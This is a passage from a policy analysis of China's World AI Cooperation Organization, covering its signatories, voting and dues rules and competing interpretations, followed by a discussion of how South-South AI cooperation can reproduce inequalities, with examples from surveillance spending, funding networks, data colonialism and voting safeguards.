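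Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A year is quick for a new intergovernmental organisation, and the negotiators saved time by leaving most of the difficult details for later. The yearly AI conference opened the day after the signing with official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, more than three times the number of signatories, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

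Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the full list.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
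| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and Southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 countries. In November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, but it is unclear which country is the 38th. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population. Standard population figures put the share closer to 40 percent, and China accounts for more than two fifths of the group's population.

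Signing the agreement does not yet bind a country, because under Article 15 the agreement enters into force only once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature was the first to approve it, on 6 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported. No third ratification was publicly known by early December, so the agreement was almost certainly not in force.

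### Who has not signed

India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt are the largest developing countries missing from the list. One of them could be the unnamed 38th member, though India's signature would almost certainly have been noticed. The Philippines, Thailand, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda are also missing. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, but Singapore, which chairs ASEAN next, has not.

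The reasons these countries have stayed out are mostly guesswork. India has a border dispute with China and refused to join its Belt and Road programme of roads, ports and power plants. But it is a large shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed and hosts, so Chinese leadership alone may not be the obstacle. A more likely reason is that India wants to lead this field itself. The Global AI Impact Commons from its New Delhi summit overlaps with what WAICO plans to do. Mexico depends heavily on trade with the United States and might expect joining to cause trouble with its neighbour for little benefit. Nigeria and Egypt have less obvious reasons, and either could still join.

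### What members agree to

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the main articles. Article 2 sets four purposes:

- developing AI that serves people and is available to all
- wider international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment
- narrower gaps in access to AI technology and services
- joint work on the risks of AI

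Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is meant to match members that need AI products or skills with members that supply them, help countries build capacity, align members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and promote interoperability. It is also meant to encourage joint research and open-source development, support the UN's work on AI governance, and cooperate with other international organisations.

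A health ministry would probably notice the matching platform first among WAICO's functions. It could save a small country months of looking for a supplier. But China is the only member whose firms build leading models, so without special rules the platform would mostly list Chinese products. None of the functions mentions testing models, although risk is one of the four purposes. The purposes and functions also do not guarantee any member a fixed amount of computing, money or training.

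The "interoperability" that Costa Rica proposed in Geneva could mean something as modest as a common format for incident reports. In WAICO, it could also mean that members adopt technical standards that Chinese firms already meet. Magliveras considers the possibility that WAICO will produce legally binding rules for AI, but the functions he lists suggest something less binding, since aligning rules and building consensus do not include the power to make law for members.

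Article 5 establishes only two permanent bodies, the Council and the Secretariat, though the Council can create further bodies as needed. The Council makes decisions and meets in plenary once a year under an elected chair, and the Secretariat carries them out. Members must elect the chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", which makes a permanent Chinese chair unlikely. The agreement does not set out the chair's powers.

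According to SESEC, the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The list does not include charities, universities or journalists' associations, although companies and individuals may give WAICO money. A company could therefore help pay for a training programme, and a Kenyan digital rights group would have no recognised role in which to question it.

### How the Council votes

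The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided at least two thirds of all members attend the session. Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for large contributors, so on paper China and Lesotho have equal voting power.

At least two thirds of the 29 members have to attend, which means 20. If only 20 attend and all of them vote, it takes a two-thirds majority of 14 to pass a decision.

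| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for the second row, but 13 out of 20 is 65 percent, slightly less than two thirds. Thirteen would be enough if one of the 20 members abstained, because international bodies normally don't count abstainers as voting, and two thirds of 19 is 12.7.

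He also warns that with only three members, a single vote could carry a decision. When two members are present, this can happen only if one of them abstains. If they vote on opposite sides, the proposal gets only half the votes and fails.

His underlying worry is still justified. If a third country ratified, China and Russia could hold a valid session without it, or outvote it if it attended. The Council has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, set each member's dues and approve new members. Countries that ratify later would join under those rules and would need two thirds of the votes to change them if others objected. China probably won't push these decisions through with so few members, because an organisation of China, Russia and one other state would embarrass it. In November China's foreign ministry was still inviting more countries to join.

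In a full Council of 38, thirteen votes against a proposal would block it. Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Indonesia would need nine allies to block a proposal that China wanted, and they could feasibly find them on a subject such as data ownership. But members that receive Chinese loans or equipment may be reluctant to join, and the voting rule cannot protect those members from such pressure.

### Who pays

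Members pay yearly dues under Article 9. The Council sets them according to each country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of the postal union puzzling. That union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The top class pays 50 units and the least developed countries pay half a unit, so a country in the top class owes a hundred times as much as Togo.

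Some invented figures show how this could work for WAICO. If the budget were $20 million, China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of four, there would be 198 units of about $101,000 each. China would owe roughly $5 million, a quarter of the budget, and a least developed country paying half a unit would owe about $50,000. Most governments could afford that, and no member would pay for the Secretariat alone.

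But dues are only one source of income. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects, and it may accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. If China or a Chinese cloud company added $50 million for training, the donor would be paying for most of what WAICO did, however dues were divided. The Council could require donors to leave the choice of courses and suppliers to the Secretariat. It would be wise to adopt such a rule before the first large gift arrives, because afterwards the recipients of the money will also vote on the rule.

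Joining and leaving are easy. Article 10 lets any state join with the Council's approval and states no criteria. Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice and paying what it still owes.

### What China has offered and delivered

At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping promised developing countries AI training and seminars, cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, lists these offers alongside comments from three specialists. The offers are well chosen. Cyclones hit Mozambique repeatedly, for example, so a better storm warning could be more useful there than a chatbot. According to Cai and Guan, weaker countries also want this kind of practical help most.

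WAICO has delivered nothing yet because it does not legally exist until a third country ratifies. In early November China was still preparing it for operation. Some help was already reaching developing countries through China's bilateral programmes, and a separate Global AI Capacity Development Network had enough member institutions for a roundtable in Shanghai in July, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). A roundtable is not the same as training engineers in countries such as Zambia to run models.

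Open models are the part of the offer that people can already use. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 for everyone, so Nigeria can download it as easily as Kenya can, and membership adds nothing unless WAICO also supplies chips, engineers or help with local languages. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in a comment for CEIAS that Chinese firms earn very little from models that anyone can run for free, and may lack the money to keep competing. WAICO's members would be relying on companies with low profits to keep releasing models for free, and the agreement gives them no right to the next version.

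Even if an offer were delivered, its results would need checking. A training programme can report thousands of participants after a series of two-day seminars, but it would be more useful to know how many of them were running or testing an AI system in their home countries a year later.

### Three readings of WAICO

China presents WAICO as a way to provide capacity that others have neglected. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a development-led, open-source path under Chinese leadership with an American one based on export controls. The contrast flatters China, which has its own reasons to oppose those controls. But the complaint about neglect has some basis. The Global Fund for AI has no publicly known pledges, and the network of safety institutes includes only one poor country. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, says American policy has been so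 changeable that China may look like the steadier partner. WAICO's first members signed a little over two weeks after Washington lifted its June order against Anthropic's models, so they would have had a recent example in mind.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, sees WAICO as a channel for Chinese norms. The central norm is "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls the internet and AI on its territory. He argues that in practice this means deference to state control of information. WAICO could spread the principle without replacing any existing forum, by training officials, convening governments and working on standards until Chinese practice came to seem normal. Its members would then defend that practice in more influential forums.

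Caster's mechanism is plausible, and WAICO's lack of a place for civil society fits his description of what China prefers. But he can't point to a WAICO course or standard as evidence, because none exists yet. He also assumes that some members are more pliable than they are. Brazil and South Africa have courts and newspapers that would resist imported censorship. The risk is greater in countries whose governments already want tools of control and would welcome them from a respectable organisation.

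Blablová herself takes a less dramatic view, calling WAICO "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Its vagueness fits a pattern in which China announces an initiative first and works out the content later, if at all. She expects WAICO to do more to bring China new partners, open markets for its AI and secure steady support at the UN than to shape governance principles directly. Norms might then spread along with Chinese models and data centres rather than through documents.

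The UN part of this is the least convincing. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's resolution on AI capacity in 2024, before WAICO existed, and WAICO's 38 members make up less than a fifth of the General Assembly. A smaller group could still be useful to China in technical bodies, where few developing countries send specialists and a coordinated position has more influence.

On present evidence, Blablová's account is the best of the three, mainly because it requires the fewest assumptions about work that has not begun. It is also the easiest to overturn, and WAICO's first budget and first year of projects should provide a good deal of evidence about whether it is right.

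| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider of neglected capacity | Spending and training places well above what China gave the same countries before July 2026 | Seminars without computing time, equipment or follow-up |
| A channel for Chinese standards and state control | Council texts that follow Chinese national standards, and courses for officials on managing online content | Published course materials, and projects that use Indian, European or American products |
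| A container for bilateral projects | Projects with China and one partner, many of them older than WAICO | Projects between other members that China neither pays for nor supplies |

These readings can both be true. A Togolese official might come home from Shanghai able to audit a hospital's AI system and convinced that the state should approve what chatbots may discuss. Researchers therefore need to look at what the courses teach as well as how many people attend. WAICO could make this simple by publishing the syllabuses and the contracts. If it refuses, it would be fair to suspect that the second reading is right, though secrecy is also common in ordinary aid contracts.

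Safety testing could provide another early sign of whether WAICO serves its members. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. WAICO could help its members by testing those models in Swahili or Indonesian and publishing the failures, which an organisation that existed mainly to promote Chinese products would have little reason to do.

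### Why Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Indonesia signed

These four countries have other partners and intend to keep them. Kenya signed its declaration with Anthropic two months after it signed in Shanghai, Cassava chose South Africa as the first site for its Nvidia chips, and Brazil and Indonesia still depend on American chips.

Joining WAICO commits the four countries to little. According to Magliveras's account of the agreement, members do not have to buy Chinese products or leave other groups, the dues are likely to be modest, and a member that wants to leave can be out in a year. As far as is known, none of the four has ratified the agreement, so they have not yet taken on even these obligations.

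In exchange they get a possible source of training and equipment, and some leverage in negotiations with American companies. Brazil, for example, is more likely to get a better price for cloud services if the supplier knows it could turn to Alibaba. The choice of signatories may reflect such practical motives. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. This is weak evidence, because governments sometimes send whichever minister is available.

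They may also have a defensive reason. If WAICO's standards spread among Kenya's neighbours, Kenyan developers will have to meet them to sell there, and Kenya would rather have a vote on their content. For the same reason, countries sit on standards committees whose work they dislike.

The policy has limits. The United States could start to treat membership as a sign of alignment with China and grant chip licences more slowly, although it gave a different reason for restricting Brazil and Indonesia in its November rule. A country can also become dependent through a series of small decisions, such as accepting a free training course, then a cheap data centre, then a health system that only one supplier can maintain.

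Waiting to ratify keeps a government's options open, but it also leaves the first Council sessions to those who have joined. If Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Indonesia ratified together before the first session, they would be four of six members, with China and Russia the other two. Four votes would be exactly the two thirds needed to carry a decision if consensus failed. The four could then require open tenders, published contracts and a limit on how much any one donor may give.

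## Inequalities that coordination can reproduce

Coordination among developing countries can create inequalities even while it reduces their dependence on rich countries. A reproduced asymmetry arises when an arrangement meant to correct inequalities of power or gain recreates them among its own members or inside their societies. For example, if Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Indonesia wrote WAICO's first rules together, China would have less control over the organisation, but Togo and Lesotho would still have to follow rules written by larger countries.

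Most inequalities existed before the arrangements that fail to remove them, so we need a comparison to tell whether coordination has reproduced one. Suppose a large country and its small neighbour both rent computing time from an American cloud company, then decide to act together. The table gives invented figures for the chip-hours each gets in a year.

| What they do | Large country | Small country | What happens to the inequality |
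|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100,000 | 10,000 | It starts at 10 to 1 |
| Sign a declaration that changes nothing | 100,000 | 10,000 | It persists |
| Share a cluster and reserve hours for the small country | 120,000 | 40,000 | It shrinks to 3 to 1 but remains |
| Share a cluster in the large country, which decides whose work runs first | 300,000 | 20,000 | It grows to 15 to 1, and the large country can now cut off the small one |

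Only the last row shows a reproduced asymmetry. The small country has twice as much computing as before, but it now depends on its neighbour as it once depended on the cloud company. That dependence would matter even if the ratio had stayed at 10 to 1. The cause of the wider gap matters too. If the large country had reached 300,000 hours because its own firms bought chips, the arrangement would not have contributed to the gap's growth.

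Five questions help to find such inequalities in a real arrangement:

- Who pays, including through loans that fall due later?
- Who decides what the arrangement does and whom it serves first?
- Who can leave, and what would leaving cost?
- Who gains skills that would remain if the arrangement ended?
- Who bears the harm if it fails or someone misuses it?

Inequality in one respect isn't necessarily a problem, since a donor that pays for most of a programme can reasonably want a say in it. The worst combination is when one party decides for people who bear the harm and cannot leave.

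### Large members and small ones

Large developing countries often claim to speak for the rest. The Chinese state commentary *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* treats the signing of the WAICO agreement as a landmark, yet about 100 of the Group of 77's 134 members have not signed. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) considers China particularly effective at the UN and in South-South groupings, and names Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba among the partners aligned with it. Saudi Arabia and Nigeria are not on WAICO's published list of signatories, and a government can support a Chinese text on capacity building without wanting China to represent it.

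India's summit in New Delhi was a milder case. Research ICT Africa puts 75 percent of the declaration's signatories in the Global South and 35 percent in the North. Those shares add up to 110 percent, but the South had a clear majority either way. Research ICT Africa also counts $250 billion in capital for infrastructure and local research, much of it apparently for data centres in India. Most other signatories received a list of voluntary initiatives. They lost little by attending, so the inequality was mainly in how much each country gained.

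Cai and Guan use "Southern romanticism" to mean stressing developing countries' right to be heard while overlooking how much those countries differ in abilities and interests. Small states that cannot afford to send delegates may still gain when a large state speaks for them, but much depends on whether they can change the text beforehand, as members of the Group of 77 can when they negotiate a joint statement.

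Funding for African technology is concentrated in a few countries. According to the newsletter Africa: The Big Deal, start-ups in Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa raised about 84 percent of the continent's start-up funding in 2024, although those countries have less than a third of its people. Cassava's five planned sites for Nvidia chips are in those four countries and Morocco. Okolo and Raji cite a study that names seven cities as emerging AI hubs, of which only Johannesburg and Lagos are in Africa.

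Private investors would favour hubs such as Nairobi even without coordination, so most of this inequality would exist anyway. A joint fund could reproduce it, for example by ranking proposals on readiness, because a proposal from Nairobi will usually have a better electricity supply and more support from consultants than one from Chad. But spreading chips evenly across the African Union's 55 members would be a mistake, since most of the chips would sit idle. The fund could build in the hubs and guarantee computing time and training to everyone else.

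### Chinese, Indian and Gulf suppliers

*Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), a study published in October by the American think tank CSIS, finds that developing countries are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand the technology they offer. Dhanani sees this as a challenge for American leadership. Buyers are concerned with the more practical question of whether the new supplier will be easier to leave than the old one.

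Chinese finance often makes it hard for governments to leave Chinese suppliers. China has become Africa's largest bilateral creditor over the past two decades, according to Ninsiima (2026) in *How Sino-African Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* reports that Chinese state banks back many projects on condition that the borrower uses Chinese suppliers. A government with such a loan has to find new money before it can change supplier. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines can switch much more easily, as soon as it has tested another model.

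Indian and Gulf suppliers raise a different difficulty because they depend on American ones. Ghosh (2026) reports in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* that G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, has agreed to deploy a supercomputer in India with chips from the American firm Cerebras. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that recent agreements aim to put American companies at the centre of Saudi and Emirati plans for AI. A Nepali university that rented time on G42's supercomputer would depend on India, the UAE and the United States.

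Suppose each of those governments has a 2 percent chance of interrupting the service in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 6 percent, three times the risk of renting directly from an American company. If the university instead kept accounts with two unrelated suppliers, each with a 2 percent risk, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.04 percent. In reality the risks are linked, because one American order could stop several suppliers, so a new supplier protects a customer only to the extent that it can operate without the old one.

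India may soon have spare computing capacity. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* describes the country's capacity as severely underused at home, even at subsidised rates. India could open this idle capacity to users in Nepal or Kenya at little cost. Doing so would strengthen its claim to lead the Global South more than another declaration would. But Rhodium Group also considers India central to American AI export strategy, so the US government might influence which foreign customers India can serve.

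In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. Avoiding that dependence is a sensible aim, although India and the UAE both still buy American chips.

Some governments gain by dealing with both the United States and China. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes how the rivalry gives bargaining power to "swing countries" such as Kazakhstan, which benefits from American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot". Experts cited in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may be running out of time to choose freely between the two.

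### Languages, villages and women

A national project can close the gap between a country and the rich world while creating a new gap among the country's own citizens. India's government built its translation platform, Bhashini, around the 22 languages listed in the constitution. In the 2011 census, about 97 percent of Indians had one of these languages as their mother tongue. The other 3 percent, about 40 million people, included some ten million speakers of Bhili. Every improvement in Hindi and Tamil services leaves these 40 million further behind other Indians. The government has begun to respond. In September 2025 its tribal affairs ministry launched Adi Vaani, a translation tool that covers Bhili and three other tribal languages.

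Differences in internet access are larger. The UN's telecoms agency estimated that 57 percent of Africa's city dwellers were online in 2024, compared with 23 percent of its rural people, and 43 percent of men compared with 31 percent of women. A badly written contract for an AI service can widen these gaps, though AI did not cause them. Suppose a ministry pays a company to bring an AI service to a million people, and reaching each person costs $2 in a city and $10 in a village. If the contract specifies only the total, the company can meet the target for $2 million by serving only city dwellers, even if the ministry didn't intend that. Requiring 300,000 of the users to be rural would raise the cost to $4.4 million.

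A separate target for women would work the same way. Design can also help, as in the Benin City tutoring programme, where girls gained more than boys.

### Surveillance sold as development

At least 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems, according to a study published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Nigeria alone spent more than $470 million on facial and number-plate recognition. The $2 billion is two thirds of what the UN wants for its Global Fund for AI.

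Companies sell cameras, facial recognition and vehicle tracking as a package and present it as help for growing cities, according to iAfrica. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that governments buy these systems on credit. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study and runs a Ugandan digital rights group, argues in Global Issues' *AI* (2026) that governments use them to monitor dissent.

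This is the worst combination of answers to the five questions. Taxpayers repay the loans, and the police or a security ministry decide whom to watch. Protesters and journalists bear the harm, and they cannot opt out because the cameras are in public streets. Any new skills probably stay with police control-room staff.

The study set out to map Chinese systems, so it cannot show whether suppliers from other countries behave any better, and a spending total doesn't show how often the police misuse what they bought. The governments also chose to buy these systems. Police in Uganda credit cameras with hundreds of arrests, and a city could want cameras for that reason but still require a judge's permission before anyone searches for a face. The study warns that governments are installing the systems with little regulation of any kind.

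### Who pays for the Southern networks

Civil society groups are often the first to object to such systems, but many of them depend on money from rich countries. In 2025, Google announced a $3 million grant to Masakhane's African languages hub. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a government agency, has helped fund the Global Index on Responsible AI. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a review of earlier research, cites findings that many large technology companies sit on governance bodies and help shape digital policy for the Global South. It also reports criticism that big philanthropy carries commercial agendas into development work.

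Donors are more likely to influence which subjects a network takes up than to get it to repeat their opinions. A technology company, for example, has an obvious reason to pay for a dataset it can train its models on, but much less reason to pay for a study of its data workers' wages.

Sharing data openly can reproduce an inequality. When African researchers publish a Hausa dataset for anyone to use, Google and a Nigerian start-up can use it equally freely, but Google has far more chips with which to profit from it. Researchers at the University of Pretoria have written a data licence, Nwulite Obodo, to address this. Its terms are easier for users in developing countries and call for others to share the benefits. But the licence is hard to enforce, because outsiders cannot easily tell what data a company used to train its models.

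People who warn against Chinese suppliers also have funders. In a brief for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Lee discusses the risk that Southeast Asian countries become trapped in a Chinese AI ecosystem. Google, which competes with Chinese suppliers, sponsored the research. The brief discloses this, so readers can take it into account. Networks that claim to represent the South should also name their funders and publish the share of their budget that comes from the largest donor.

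### The data colonialism argument

Many critics see all this as a kind of colonialism. Okolo and Raji call dependence on foreign AI systems "technological colonialism", and CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that developing countries recognise a risk of "digital colonialism". Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, meant something more exact, and they restated it a year later in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019). Their argument goes roughly like this:

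1. Historic colonialism took resources on a vast scale and made the taking seem normal. This was its function, whatever form it took.
2. Companies now take data continuously from ordinary life, through phones, workplaces and household devices, and turn the data into profit.
3. This taking also comes to seem normal, because law and business treat data as a raw material that belongs to nobody and is "just there".
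4. The only precedent for so large a new supply of resources is the colonial expansion that began around 1500.
5. So today's data collection is the first step in a new colonialism.

Couldry and Mejias say they mean the term "data colonialism" literally, and they see the United States and China as its two main centres of power. Their argument applies to phone users in Berlin as well as Nairobi, so it does not by itself explain why developing countries do worse.

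The first premise attracts the most criticism because it leaves out conquest and slavery, which many people consider essential to colonialism. Mejias (2019), in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, replies that the comparison is with how colonialism dispossessed people, not how it looked. A private firm can also be a colonial power, as the East India Company was. But a definition this broad could include almost any large and unjust business. A Dutch student thesis, *'AI colonialism' is a conceptual metaphor*, proposes a stricter definition, in which institutions must dehumanise people and undermine their self-determination. By that standard, recording what someone buys may be unfair without being colonial.

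The second premise also weakens the comparison. A farmer who lost land could no longer plant it, whereas someone whose data a company copies still has the data. For Couldry and Mejias, the loss is that people become subject to companies that can observe and influence their lives. That loss can be serious, but it calls for different remedies than the loss of a farm.

Others find the theory too vague. Speakers on a panel described in the University of Cape Town's *Are emerging technologies colonial?* (2023) complained that some accounts never name a coloniser or a colonised people. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* warns that talk of empire can produce polemic instead of analysis.

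The objection about local choice is stronger. Milan and Treré want research on data in the South to centre on people's own agency, and *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* argues that the theory treats colonialism as a fixed essence, which fits China especially badly. According to El Kadi's *Local Agency Is Shaping China's Digital Footprint in the Gulf* (2025), Chinese firms there have adapted to local rules instead of imposing a Chinese model. But the Gulf states are rich customers, and a poorer country such as Chad could not expect the same treatment.

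A fish seller might borrow 1,000 rupees every morning and repay 1,200 at night. If an app records her repayments for eight months, a new lender might trust her enough to ask for only 1,050. She would save 150 rupees a day, but the company behind the app might also sell her record to people she has never heard of. The theory explains the sale well but barely addresses the saving, which may be why she would sign up.

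The labour market for AI data work follows colonial patterns only in part. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of data work in four countries, found that French AI producers' links with French-speaking Africa closely repeat colonial patterns. It also found that workers in Venezuela and Brazil, among other places, shape AI systems built in the United States, which colonial history alone would not explain. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, shows that digital rights activists from the Global South helped to develop the critique of digital colonialism, so it was not simply imported from academia.

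The argument is most useful for explaining why individual consent protects people so poorly, since one person deleting an app makes little difference. Couldry and Mejias discuss a legal proposal by the scholar Julie Cohen to limit how far companies can combine separate sets of data. A health ministry could apply it now by forbidding a supplier to merge clinic records with any other data.

### When an unequal deal is better than none

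Defenders of unequal arrangements can point out that the weakest may still gain from them, as in Kenyan data work. In the University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), the scholar De Vries argues that the workers need better protection, but that the jobs also provide income where there are few alternatives. Ending the contracts would not help workers who have no other job to go to.

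The small country with the 15-to-1 deal could say the same. It gets an extra 10,000 chip-hours a year, worth $30,000 at $3 an hour. But suppose it gives up its old cloud contract, and replacing the shared cluster in a hurry would cost $100,000. The deal then pays only if the chance of a cut-off is below 30 percent a year. Most neighbours are less likely than that to cut it off, so it should probably accept.

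It should also ask for more, because the large country might well agree to reserved hours rather than give up the project. Comparing a deal only with no deal makes almost any terms look fair. The defence is weaker still when some people gain and others suffer. A camera system may benefit a government and harm its critics, and a net gain for the country does not compensate someone the police arrest for attending a protest.

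### Safeguards and how they have worked

Rotating leadership gives more countries a turn at setting the agenda. India used its turn as summit host to put development first. But a country has to be able to afford its turn, and no AI summit has yet been held in a low-income country.

A fund helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they had phased out the main group of these chemicals by 2010. Since the 1990s, the fund's committee has had seven members from developing countries and seven from rich ones, and the chair alternates between the two groups every year. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. This rule stops rich countries from outvoting poor ones, but it doesn't protect small developing countries from large ones. China received more of the money than any other country,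 largely because it produced so many of the chemicals.

WAICO could adapt the idea by also requiring a majority among its least developed members. About ten of its signatories are on the UN's list of least developed countries, and under its two-thirds rule the other members could outvote all of them together. The added requirement would prevent that, but it might also slow the organisation down, so WAICO could limit it to decisions on dues, budgets and the choice of projects.

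Contracts can make it easier to change supplier. Cai and Guan propose clauses against lock-in for cooperation agreements, and Europe already has similar rules for cloud services. A European law in effect since September 2025 lets customers leave with two months' notice, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already dropped their exit fees in 2024. Yet in July 2025 Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed cloud provider in a year. Customers build their software around one company's tools and train their staff to use them. A legal right to leave is therefore of limited use to a ministry whose engineers have never tried to switch. The contract should also cover the cost of a yearly rehearsal in which local staff move one small service to another provider.

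Reserving a share of funds for the poorest members has worked reasonably well in climate finance. The Green Climate Fund, which UN member states set up in 2010, aims to spend at least half of its money for adapting to climate change in the most vulnerable countries, and it has met this target. But most of the fund's money still passes through UN agencies, development banks and other international bodies, so the reserved share brings projects to these countries without ensuring that local organizations learn to run them.

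A shared computing cluster could reserve hours in the same way, provided they don't go to waste. The hypothetical 1,000-chip cluster costs $20 million a year. If it set aside a fifth of its hours for its poorest members and those members used only half of them, the idle time would cost $2 million. The cluster could release unused hours to other members each week and charge for them. That income could pay engineers in the poorest countries, who could then use more of the reserved hours the following year.
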